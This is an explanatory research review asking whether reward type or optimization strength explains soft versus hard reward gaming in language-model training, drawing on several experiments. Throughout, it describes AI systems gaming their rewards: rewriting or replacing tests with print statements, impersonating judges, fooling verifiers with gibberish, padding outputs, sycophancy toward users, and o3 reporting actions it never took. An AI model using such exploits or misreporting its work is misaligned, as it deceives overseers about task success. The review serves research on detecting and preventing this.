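# Does the type of reward signal or the strength of optimization explain soft and hard reward gaming?

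## Soft gaming, hard gaming and two explanations of the difference

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score without achieving what its designers wanted. It arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system receives a numerical reward for each attempt and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The reward stands in for a goal that nobody can measure fully, such as helpful conversation or working software, so it can rise even when the system doesn't meet the goal.

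Large language models game their rewards in two ways. In soft gaming, the answers gradually get longer or more flattering to the user, and the reward rises faster than the quality. In hard gaming, the model finds a trick. For example, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, including a plan to make a verification function always return true.

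Most reports of soft gaming come from training in which a second neural network supplies the reward, and most reports of hard gaming come from training in which a fixed program checks the answer. Perhaps the two kinds of reward have different weaknesses. But developers who use program checks also tend to train harder against them, and the extra training may be why models find ways to cheat the checks.

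### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call this distribution the policy. In each round of training, the policy produces responses, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that higher-scoring responses become more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The policy then trains on the reward model's score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective, which the policy should make as large as possible:

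average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from where it began, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy under this objective has a known form, which *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses as a baseline. This policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one response scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's therefore grows by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Lowering β is one way to optimize harder, as are taking more training steps, drawing more samples and raising the learning rate.

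Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program, called a verifier. The verifier might run unit tests on code or compare a final answer with a known solution, and it usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This kind of reward is a programmatic signal, while a reward model's score and a language model judge's verdict are both learned signals.

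Many developers run RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and GRPO turns the reward rᵢ of each response into an advantage Aᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. For example, if unit tests accept two of eight attempts at a programming problem, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each accepted program gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If one accepted program solves the problem and the other only prints the tests' expected outputs, both still get +1.73,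 because the formula uses only the reward. If the printing program had been the only one to pass, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the group would provide no training signal.

A graded score gives different results in the same formula. Suppose a reward model scores eight responses from 1.0 to 1.7 in steps of 0.1, and the scores happen to rise with length. The longest response gets an advantage of +1.53, the shortest gets −1.53, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. If the steps shrink to 0.01, the advantages stay the same because the division removes the scale. Even a faint preference for length in the reward model can therefore push towards longer answers as strongly as a large one, provided nothing else separates the responses in the group.

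### Definitions that leave the signal out

Soft and hard gaming have to be defined only by what the policy does. If soft gaming meant exploiting a reward model and hard gaming meant exploiting a verifier, the link between the type of reward signal and the form of gaming would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

Soft gaming is a gradual shift in a graded feature of ordinary responses, such as length or agreement, that raises reward more than it raises quality. Hard gaming is a discrete strategy that earns full or nearly full reward with little or no progress on the task. Both definitions describe a pattern across many responses. A single wrong answer that a checker accepts is an accepted error, and any model will produce some of these before reward training begins. Both definitions also require a gold measure, which is a trusted measure of real success that isn't used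 in training.

Researchers have no agreed definition of soft and hard gaming, and they mostly classify reward gaming in other ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward from gaps in the learning environment, but treats the boundary as fuzzy because reward and environment jointly specify the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which is visible in the model's written reasoning, from implicit hacking, which is concealed by a plausible but fabricated chain of thought. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) reconciled the labels of eleven public datasets into six categories of behaviour, which run from style gaming and sycophancy to reward tampering and deception. They warn readers not to treat this order as a scale of severity.

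Wang and colleagues come closer to the soft and hard pair with four levels of exploitation:

- Feature level: the policy amplifies surface traits that go with high scores, such as verbosity or politeness.
- Representation level: it takes shortcuts in the work itself, for instance by fabricating the reasoning behind an answer.
- Evaluator level: it manipulates the reward model, judge or verifier.
- Environment level: it tampers with tests, logs or tools.

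Feature-level exploitation is nearly always soft gaming, and environment-level exploitation is nearly always hard. The levels in between include both kinds, since a policy can gradually increase its flattery of a judge or fool it at once by planting an instruction in the answer. The scheme does little to identify the cause of the difference, because a survey of published cases cannot hold one factor fixed while varying the other. Wang and colleagues list RLHF as a typical setting for the feature level and RLVR for the representation level, which fits the explanation based on the type of reward signal. They also describe policies as moving up the levels when capability and optimization pressure grow, which fits the explanation based on the strength of optimization.

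*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from task gaming, which is cheating on a task described in the prompt. For example, the evaluation organization METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a fine-tuning script. After several failed attempts, the model changed the script so that it copied the reference model and added random noise to the weights to simulate training. This strategy is hard gaming by any definition, but we can't tell from the episode which reward led to it, or whether a faulty reward was involved at all. Models can also learn task gaming in other ways, such as by training on documents about reward hacking. Cheating in deployment is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and the useful evidence comes from training runs with a known reward.

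### Three borderline cases

Code that special-cases the visible tests can be hard or soft gaming. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs only those tests can reward code that does not implement the intended function. A program that is only a table of test inputs and expected outputs earns full reward without making any progress on the task, and Quan and colleagues classify such hardcoded lookups as evaluation gaming, along with test modification. A program that handles nearly every input but has one special branch for a test it kept failing has made most of the progress, so it does not fit the definition of hard gaming. On a fresh set of tests, the table fails nearly all of them and the patched program passes most. If such patches slowly multiply over training while the programs remain mostly sound, the policy is gaming softly under a programmatic signal.

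By contrast, a fluent wrong answer that a judge accepts can be soft or hard gaming. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on the robustness of reward models, classes it as a confident error, under the heading of style over substance. The gaming is soft if polish and score rise together across all of the policy's answers, right and wrong, but hard if one form of words wins whatever the question. Li and colleagues cite work in which language-model judges accepted non-word symbols and generic openings to a chain of reasoning. A policy that answered every question with such an opening would be hard gaming a learned reward.

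An answer that lists every candidate is hard to classify. Suppose a checker searches the response for the correct option out of four. A policy that names one option at random passes a quarter of the time, one that names two passes half the time, and one that names all four always passes. Naming all four is hard gaming, but the number of options named is a graded feature, and each additional option raises the pass rate. It seems best to classify the policy as it is when measured and to record separately how it got there. The route affects how much the amount of sampling matters, because a policy needs a lucky discovery to find an exploit all at once but not to drift into it gradually.

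### Two claims that could be false

According to the signal explanation, the type of reward determines the form of gaming. If the same starting policy is trained equally hard on a learned signal and on a programmatic one, it should drift under the learned signal and find tricks under the programmatic one. The proposed mechanism is that the two signals score small changes differently. A reward model may score a slightly longer response slightly higher, so training can raise the score gradually from almost any ordinary response. A pass-or-fail check gives no credit for a near miss or for extra polish, so only a change that turns a fail into a pass raises the score. The explanation is wrong if hard gaming appears as readily under learned rewards as under programmatic ones at equal optimization strength, or if changing the signal doesn't change the form of gaming.

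According to the optimization explanation, the strength of training determines whether gaming is soft or hard, regardless of what computes the reward. Light training mostly changes how often the policy does things it already does often, which produces small shifts in ordinary features. Heavy training draws so many samples, and lets the policy change so much, that rare exploits appear and then become dominant. This explanation fails if a learned signal produces only more drift however strong the training is, or if hard gaming under a verifier appears after very little training.

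Researchers disagree about whether harder training favours exploits at all. Li and colleagues describe one account of RLVR in which the trained model inherits its hacks from the base model, and another in which reinforcement learning amplifies them. In theory, inheritance is more likely, because two responses with equal reward keep their original odds in the optimum given earlier. Exploits and real solutions would therefore stay in the same proportion however small β became. But actual training takes gradual steps on parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty. Li and colleagues found in a small experimental model that the proportion could then move in either direction.

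Crossing the two factors gives four cells:

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Learned signal | Signal explanation: soft gaming. Optimization explanation: soft gaming. | Signal explanation: more soft gaming. Optimization explanation: hard gaming. |
| Programmatic signal | Signal explanation: hard gaming, where the policy happens to sample an exploit. Optimization explanation: soft gaming or hardly any. | Signal explanation: hard gaming. Optimization explanation: hard gaming. |

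The two explanations make the same predictions for weak training on a learned signal and for strong training on a programmatic one. Many reports fit both explanations because these are roughly the conditions of classic RLHF and recent reasoning training, respectively. The explanations' predictions differ for strong training on a learned signal and weak training on a programmatic one. But if a lightly trained policy never samples an exploit, its verifier has no exploit to accept, so the absence of hard gaming does not count against the signal explanation.

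### Why past training runs cannot separate them

In April 2025, Nathan Lambert, who teaches and writes about language model training, divided the history of over-optimization into three eras in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. He uses the term for what happens when the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from. In the era of reinforcement learning for control, simulated environments were brittle. In his example, a simulated half-cheetah learned to cartwheel instead of run because cartwheels maximized its forward speed. For the RLHF era, he blames poor reward functions and recalls overtrained models that repeated random tokens. In the RLVR era, he writes, over-optimization makes models highly effective and also stranger. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, produced reports of actions it had not taken.

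Lambert's general definition concerns the relative strength of the optimizer, while his account of the RLHF era concerns the quality of the signal, so his work can be cited for either explanation. Two of his examples do not fit the usual pairing. In the cheetah example, a discrete trick appeared under a fixed formula long before reasoning models existed. The random-token example is more informative. A model that scores well by repeating one word has made no progress on any task, which is hard gaming, yet its score came from a reward model. *Lecture 9*, from a later course by Lambert, describes policies that repeat rare tokens because those tokens hit artifacts in the reward model's training. Taken at face value, this supports the optimization explanation, since the hard gaming occurred under a learned signal that developers had optimized too far. The evidence is anecdotal, however, with no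 record of how many steps the training took or how far the policy had moved.

The clearest public case of soft gaming dates from the same month. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test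 for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

The episode fits the definition well. Agreement is a matter of degree, the responses were otherwise ordinary, and ratings rose while quality by OpenAI's own standards fell. The episode is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI reports changing the mix of rewards and does not mention harder training, which suggests that the reward signal can determine the direction in which a model's behavior drifts. The episode does not show what the same ratings would have produced under much heavier optimization. Even the role of the ratings is uncertain, because the same update also changed how memory was handled and added fresher data.

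Soft gaming continued after that era. Rogero reports that several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in 2026. OpenAI's reward model for a "Nerdy" persona had scored outputs that mentioned such creatures above similar outputs that did not. The models trained with it picked up the habit, and later models were trained on their outputs. A learned reward model therefore produced drift during the reasoning era, as the signal explanation predicts, but Rogero does not say how strong the optimization was.

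Between classic RLHF and reasoning training at least five things changed, and they changed together:

- The signal. Programs took over much of the scoring from reward models. The switch was not clean: Lambert suspects that OpenAI also used language-model judges in volume for o3.
- The KL penalty. RLHF relied on it to hold the policy near its starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a coefficient of only 0.001 for the R1-Zero model, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the anchor moved along with the model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set the coefficient to zero.
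- The number of samples. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than RLHF used. DeepSeek drew 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses.
- Tool access. A policy that can only write text has no way to edit a test file. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, and an agent with tools can reach the machinery that grades it.
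- Capability. Stronger models can plan longer exploits. Rogero finds that hacking has grown more sophisticated as models have improved, but that results are mixed on whether better models hack more often.

The samples and the KL penalty are both aspects of optimization strength, though researchers have no single scale for comparing the strength of an RLHF run with that of a reasoning run. Tools and capability are part of neither explanation, and either could produce hard gaming even if the type of reward signal and the strength of optimization contributed nothing.

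DeepSeek's training choices show how the type of reward signal and the strength of optimization become tied together. The company kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen them succumb to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that more steps could lead to hacking. Because developers who make such choices expect hacking, they train only lightly on learned rewards and save heavy training for the verifier. As a result, almost no published models combine a learned reward with strong optimization.

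A comparison of two models from one family has the same problem. On a benchmark of reward hacking with tools, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained base. The shared base removes many of the usual differences between models. But R1-Zero was trained at length against programmatic checks, so it differs from DeepSeek-V3 in both the type of reward signal and the strength of optimization. Separating the two would require a third model from the same base, trained for as many steps as R1-Zero but on a reward model's score.

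## Whether programmatic signals are more exploitable in themselves

DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it considered them easier to exploit than programmatic rewards. Wu and Tang (2026), by contrast, argue in *From Rebound to Remedy* that the risk of hacking grows when the reward comes from running a program, because the model can then interact with an execution environment and cheat in ways that standard RLHF does not allow. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of training methods, supports DeepSeek's view, describing trained reward models as the most susceptible to hacking and rule-based verifiers as the default choice for mathematics.

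Much of the signal explanation's appeal comes from Wu and Tang's view. If programs are easier to cheat than reward models even when training is equally strong, the switch from reward models to verifiers could explain the hard gaming of the reasoning era without harder training as a cause.

### Four premises and their objections

The argument that programs are exploitable in themselves has four premises:

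- A program accepts some wrong responses.
- It gives those responses the full reward.
- It gives them the reward every time they appear.
- When the policy is an agent with tools, the program may sit where the policy can alter it.

Programmatic signals, such as test suites for code, can accept wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Verifiers can also contain bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives the example of a checker that counts anything a program prints as evidence that the program works.

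However, how often a program accepts wrong answers depends on the task. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference answer. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, often because the format was unexpected, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". These rejections can slow learning, but the policy can't exploit them. Reward models and judges accept wrong answers too, so accepting some wrong answers does not set programs apart.

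Any pass-or-fail check does give full reward to an exploit that passes it, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the average reward can then rise while correctness falls. But a real solution earns the same reward, so the policy gains from the exploit only where solving the task is harder. A judge that answers yes or no also gives full reward to an exploit it accepts. A reward model can do worse, because its score often has no upper limit and it can score a degenerate response higher than any genuine one.

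Zhang most emphasizes the persistence of errors. A weak test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it on every attempt. Earlier studies of verifier noise flipped verdicts at random, independently on each attempt, and RLVR tolerated up to 15% of such flips with little loss in performance. Random flips average out over training, while a persistent error keeps rewarding the same wrong program. However, a frozen reward model also gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors persist too.

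In Zhang's own experiment, persistent reward errors did little damage. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems, for 400 steps with each of five random seeds. One arm was rewarded using the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a larger set of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out problems the models trained on the larger set finished only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of reward that went to false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives and judged about 48% of them to be wrong code rather than artifacts of the test suites. The experiment used small models and short training,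 and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale. It is still a clear case in which a program gave some incorrect code full reward every time and the policy did not learn to produce more of it.

The danger that an agent will alter its tests is real, but it comes from what the agent has permission to edit. Developers can make a test file read-only. An agent that could edit a language-model judge's instructions, or the file that records the judge's verdicts, would have the same opportunity to cheat as one that could edit a test.

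### Five properties of a reward signal

The argument runs together five properties: whether a program or a model computes the reward, whether the reward is binary or graded, whether it is deterministic or noisy, which errors it accepts, and whether the policy can write to the grader. Programs and models can each have any of the other four:

| Property | Example with a program | Example with a trained model |
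|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | An exact match with the known answer | A judge's yes-or-no verdict |
| Graded reward | The share of tests passed | A reward model's score |
| Deterministic reward | Fixed unit tests | A frozen reward model |
| Noisy reward | Tests that draw random inputs | Verdicts that a judge samples at random |
| Accepted errors | Wrong code in cases the tests do not cover | Fluent solutions with a wrong answer |
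| Grader the policy can alter | A test file in the agent's workspace | Judge instructions in the same workspace |

An ideal experiment would replace a program with a model as the source of reward and keep the signal's other properties the same. This is hard because a new source nearly always accepts different errors. As an approximation, several research groups have changed the signal while keeping the starting model and training recipe fixed, unlike in the comparison between RLHF and reasoning training.

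### Replacing a program with a model

Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with GRPO on the same mathematics problems, using several verifiers. In one run, a program compared each final answer with the reference. In the other runs, a language model also checked answers the program rejected, so a correct answer in an unusual format could still earn reward. As a gold measure of correctness, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 sampled problems at each saved checkpoint.

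With an off-the-shelf verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, the policy averaged 58.3% across six benchmarks at its best, compared with 55.1% with the program alone, and the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. The team then fine-tuned the verifier, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed test of difficult cases. But after about 450 iterations of training with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose far above GPT-4o's grades, accuracy dropped, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

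This is hard gaming of a learned signal, in a training recipe where the program alone led to no gaming. The signal explanation predicts the reverse. The policy exploited only the fine-tuned model-based verifier, so the experiment does not show that all such verifiers are fragile. Learned verifiers also varied widely in how often they accepted prepared attacks. One 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, trained to output a verdict without reasoning, accepted at most 0.4% of the attacks in each of six representative categories. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted 61.6% of wrong answers that came with a claim that someone had checked them.

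Such tests do not reliably predict which weakness a policy will find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies this question for language-model judges. The off-the-shelf verifier accepted gibberish about 21% of the time and the fine-tuned one about 11%, yet the policy used gibberish against the fine-tuned one.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, made the judge's task harder by withholding the reference answer. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps. The judge, a frozen language model, received each problem and proposed solution and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a calibrated version of its preference for "yes" over "no".

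The judges accepted a growing share of answers, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. Across twelve pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level. Under a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% by step 150, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under a 1-billion-parameter judge from another family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

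Wang then repeated the recipe with a program that compared the final number with the known answer. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe could improve this policy's accuracy when the reward was right. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Its failure to improve under the judges is therefore weak evidence against them, but its steep declines are still evidence that the judges were at fault.

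The exploits were fluent wrong answers. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution. Even against the smallest judge, Wang saw no trick strings, and the answers that fooled it were about as long as the others. These answers share no discrete strategy, so the gaming is soft in form. It can still be as damaging as a hard exploit, as the policy with 100% acceptance and 2% accuracy shows.

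Wang's judges also varied a great deal among themselves. To compare them, Wang measured how much of each judge's remaining room for false acceptance the policy had used up:

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial false-positive rate) / (1 − initial false-positive rate)

For the smaller policy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47 by steps 101 to 150, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.37. The fraction was 0.67 for a Llama judge and 0.85 for an OLMo judge. All three judges were frozen language models with the same prompt and nearly the same number of parameters, so knowing only that a reward is learned does little to predict how far a policy can exploit it.

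*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison with much stronger models. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces human raters. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. In one arm, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution without a reference answer. In another, a program checked the final answer.

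Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 77.3% with the answer checker and 72.6% with the judge. Under the judge, accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The policy had begun to insert commentary that impersonated the judge. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

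Impersonating the judge is the kind of discrete strategy that defines hard gaming, and it emerged under a learned signal. It is less clear whether the whole episode qualifies as hard gaming, because Kenton and colleagues associate the impersonation with high reward for incorrect answers but do not isolate how much reward it earned. A policy could also add a passage impersonating the judge to correct solutions.

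In all three experiments, the program was harder to game than at least some of the models. This is partly because the programs used by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues had the correct answer, while the judges did not. Access to the answer cannot be the full explanation, because Huang and colleagues gave their verifiers the reference answer and the policy still fooled one of them. Mathematics also suits programs unusually well, because a problem with one short answer leaves little for a checker to miss, while a coding task can have endless wrong solutions that pass a few tests. These experiments therefore refute the claim that programs are always easier to exploit, but they do not show that programs are always harder to exploit.

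### Which wrong answers the signal accepts

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compares two verifiers that are both programs. In each puzzle, the policy gets descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One verifier checks only whether the proposed rule gives every listed train its correct label. A policy can satisfy it without finding any rule, by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound and so on. The stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars before it applies the rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

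The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. Under the lenient verifier, the lenient and strict scores rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. Under the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

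Listing the trains is hard gaming, and here it depended on which errors the verifier accepted. Both verifiers were programs, so the source of the reward cannot explain the difference. The training evidence is a single pair of runs on one family of puzzles, but the renaming test also exposed the shortcut in finished models. GPT-5, for example, wrote an apparent rule that only listed particular cars by name.

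Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, varied the accepted errors more finely. Their model had to explain the decisions of an access-control program, which allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the team could compute exactly which of them settle each decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites:

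F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven degraded versions of this reward, while the exact version scored every response without affecting training. One degraded version rewarded only sufficiency. Citing an extra feature cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, so a policy can pad its explanations without lowering its reward. If three features determine a decision and the explanation cites eight, including those three, the explanation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8. Its F1 is therefore 0.55, but its sufficiency reward is 1.

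The policy learned to pad. In one run, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and in a second run it rose from 5.1 to 8.6. On held-out cases, the sufficiency reward ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The table gives the exact score after training for each version of the reward, with two numbers where the team used two random seeds:

| Reward used in training | Exact score at the end (0.731 at the start) |
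|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors in reading 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors in reading 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in reading 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Related features treated as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One access rule missing from the verifier | 0.875, 0.840 |
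| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The sufficiency result is soft gaming of a programmatic signal, since the explanations remained ordinary while a graded property of them drifted. The padding was in the cited features, and the explanations used slightly fewer words by the end. The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it only identified which features an explanation cited, and the team tested it with one seed. A judge that also rates the explanation's quality can go wrong in many more ways.

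Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict the damage before training. They estimated each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether the verifier overrated or underrated explanations on average. In the original runs, the loss in exact score relative to training on the exact reward was roughly

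loss ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps with any signal

where β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated explanations and 0.77 for those that underrated them. An overrating verifier can reward a degenerate behaviour that the policy is able to learn, while an underrating one mostly wastes good examples.

The size of these effects did not replicate. With sufficiency as the reward, the loss was 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs on a second implementation. It was positive in all ten and exceeded two standard errors in seven. None of the explanations the team tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the difference. Overrating verifiers again did more damage than underrating ones, but the values of β changed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a reward that ignores padding encourages padding,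 but it does not establish the size of the effect.

The same omission has the same effect when a language model does the scoring. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points in human critiques. It learned to write too many critiques, which raised the training reward and lowered benchmark performance. The researchers then switched to an F1 score, which penalizes irrelevant points. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, and the researchers had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition.

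Changing which errors a judge accepts can also reduce gaming without changing the source of the reward. Kenton and colleagues trained their policy in debates, where it wrote both a solution and a critique arguing that the solution was wrong, and the same frozen judge read both. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the answer checker. The critiques needed a word limit because, in preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

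A stronger verifier also reduced exploitation, but did not eliminate it, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Language models acted as verifiers by checking responses against lists of criteria, and a panel of stronger models served as the reference. When the training verifier was weak, the panel initially rejected about 39% of the criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, for policies of three different sizes.

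A verifier's overall error rate is a poor predictor of these outcomes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment on a simple task in which the researchers chose the verifier's errors by hand. Depending on the pattern of errors, learning slowed down, stalled or collapsed. Neither the total error rate nor Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, reliably predicted which. Two verifiers with the same accuracy can therefore lead to very different training results.

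### Binary or graded, exact or noisy

The mechanism proposed to explain the signal's effect depends on whether the reward is graded or binary, regardless of what computes it. If that mechanism is right, a program that gives graded rewards should produce drift, and a judge that gives binary rewards should produce tricks.

Several of the experiments fit this version. The graded sufficiency reward was a program, and the policy drifted towards padding. Wang's judges also gave graded rewards, and the exploits looked like ordinary errors. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier marked answers only as correct or incorrect, and the policy exploited it with single-character answers. Kenton and colleagues' experiment fits less well, because they averaged eight sampled verdicts for each solution into a graded reward, yet the policy adopted a discrete trick. The experiments also differed in model size,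 task and length of training, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Few studies directly compare graded rewards with coarser ones, and those that do not record the form of gaming. *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic dialogue, compared a reward model's continuous score with a discrete version of the same score. The discrete version performed better and delayed the onset of reward hacking. In this case, a coarser signal made a learned reward harder to exploit, contrary to the idea that pass-or-fail rewards are more exploitable. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tested grading in a programmatic reward by replacing an exact answer match with a graded measure of word overlap and leaving everything else the same. The average score on five benchmarks was 48.0 with the exact match and 48.2 with the graded reward. These scores measure accuracy rather than gaming, so they show only that grading made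 little difference to what the model learned there.

A binary check can also fail without being exploited. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct decision, nearly every response soon earned full reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The explanations got slightly worse because the reward did not depend on their quality.

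The same experiment also tested noise by giving each of ten features a 15% chance of being misread, so about 80% of responses contained at least one misread feature. The policy ended below its starting score, but it did not pad its explanations or settle on any other exploit. Random errors favour no particular behaviour, so they mostly weaken learning. Removing noise does not protect a judge whose errors are systematic. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts to reduce random variation, and the policy still exploited the judge.

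### Write access to the grader

The largest effect in any of these experiments came from changing what the models were allowed to edit. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium- and high-difficulty programming problems from the LeetCode website. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. In one condition, the models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt told them to. In the other condition, they couldn't change that function.

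After 200 training steps, Wu and Tang gave all the models write access and measured how often they rewrote the tests. Phi-4-mini did so in 99.9% of cases if it had trained with write access, and in 2.5% if it had not. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 78.9% and 1.9%. The models trained with access also solved fewer problems honestly. When Wu and Tang removed access, the Phi-4-mini trained with it solved 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the version trained without it.

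The hacking developed in three phases. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions could not pass the new ones. For about the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they returned to rewriting, this time replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail. Success at the real task affected whether and when they returned to rewriting. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward from correct solutions that it never went back, although Llama-3.2-3B still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

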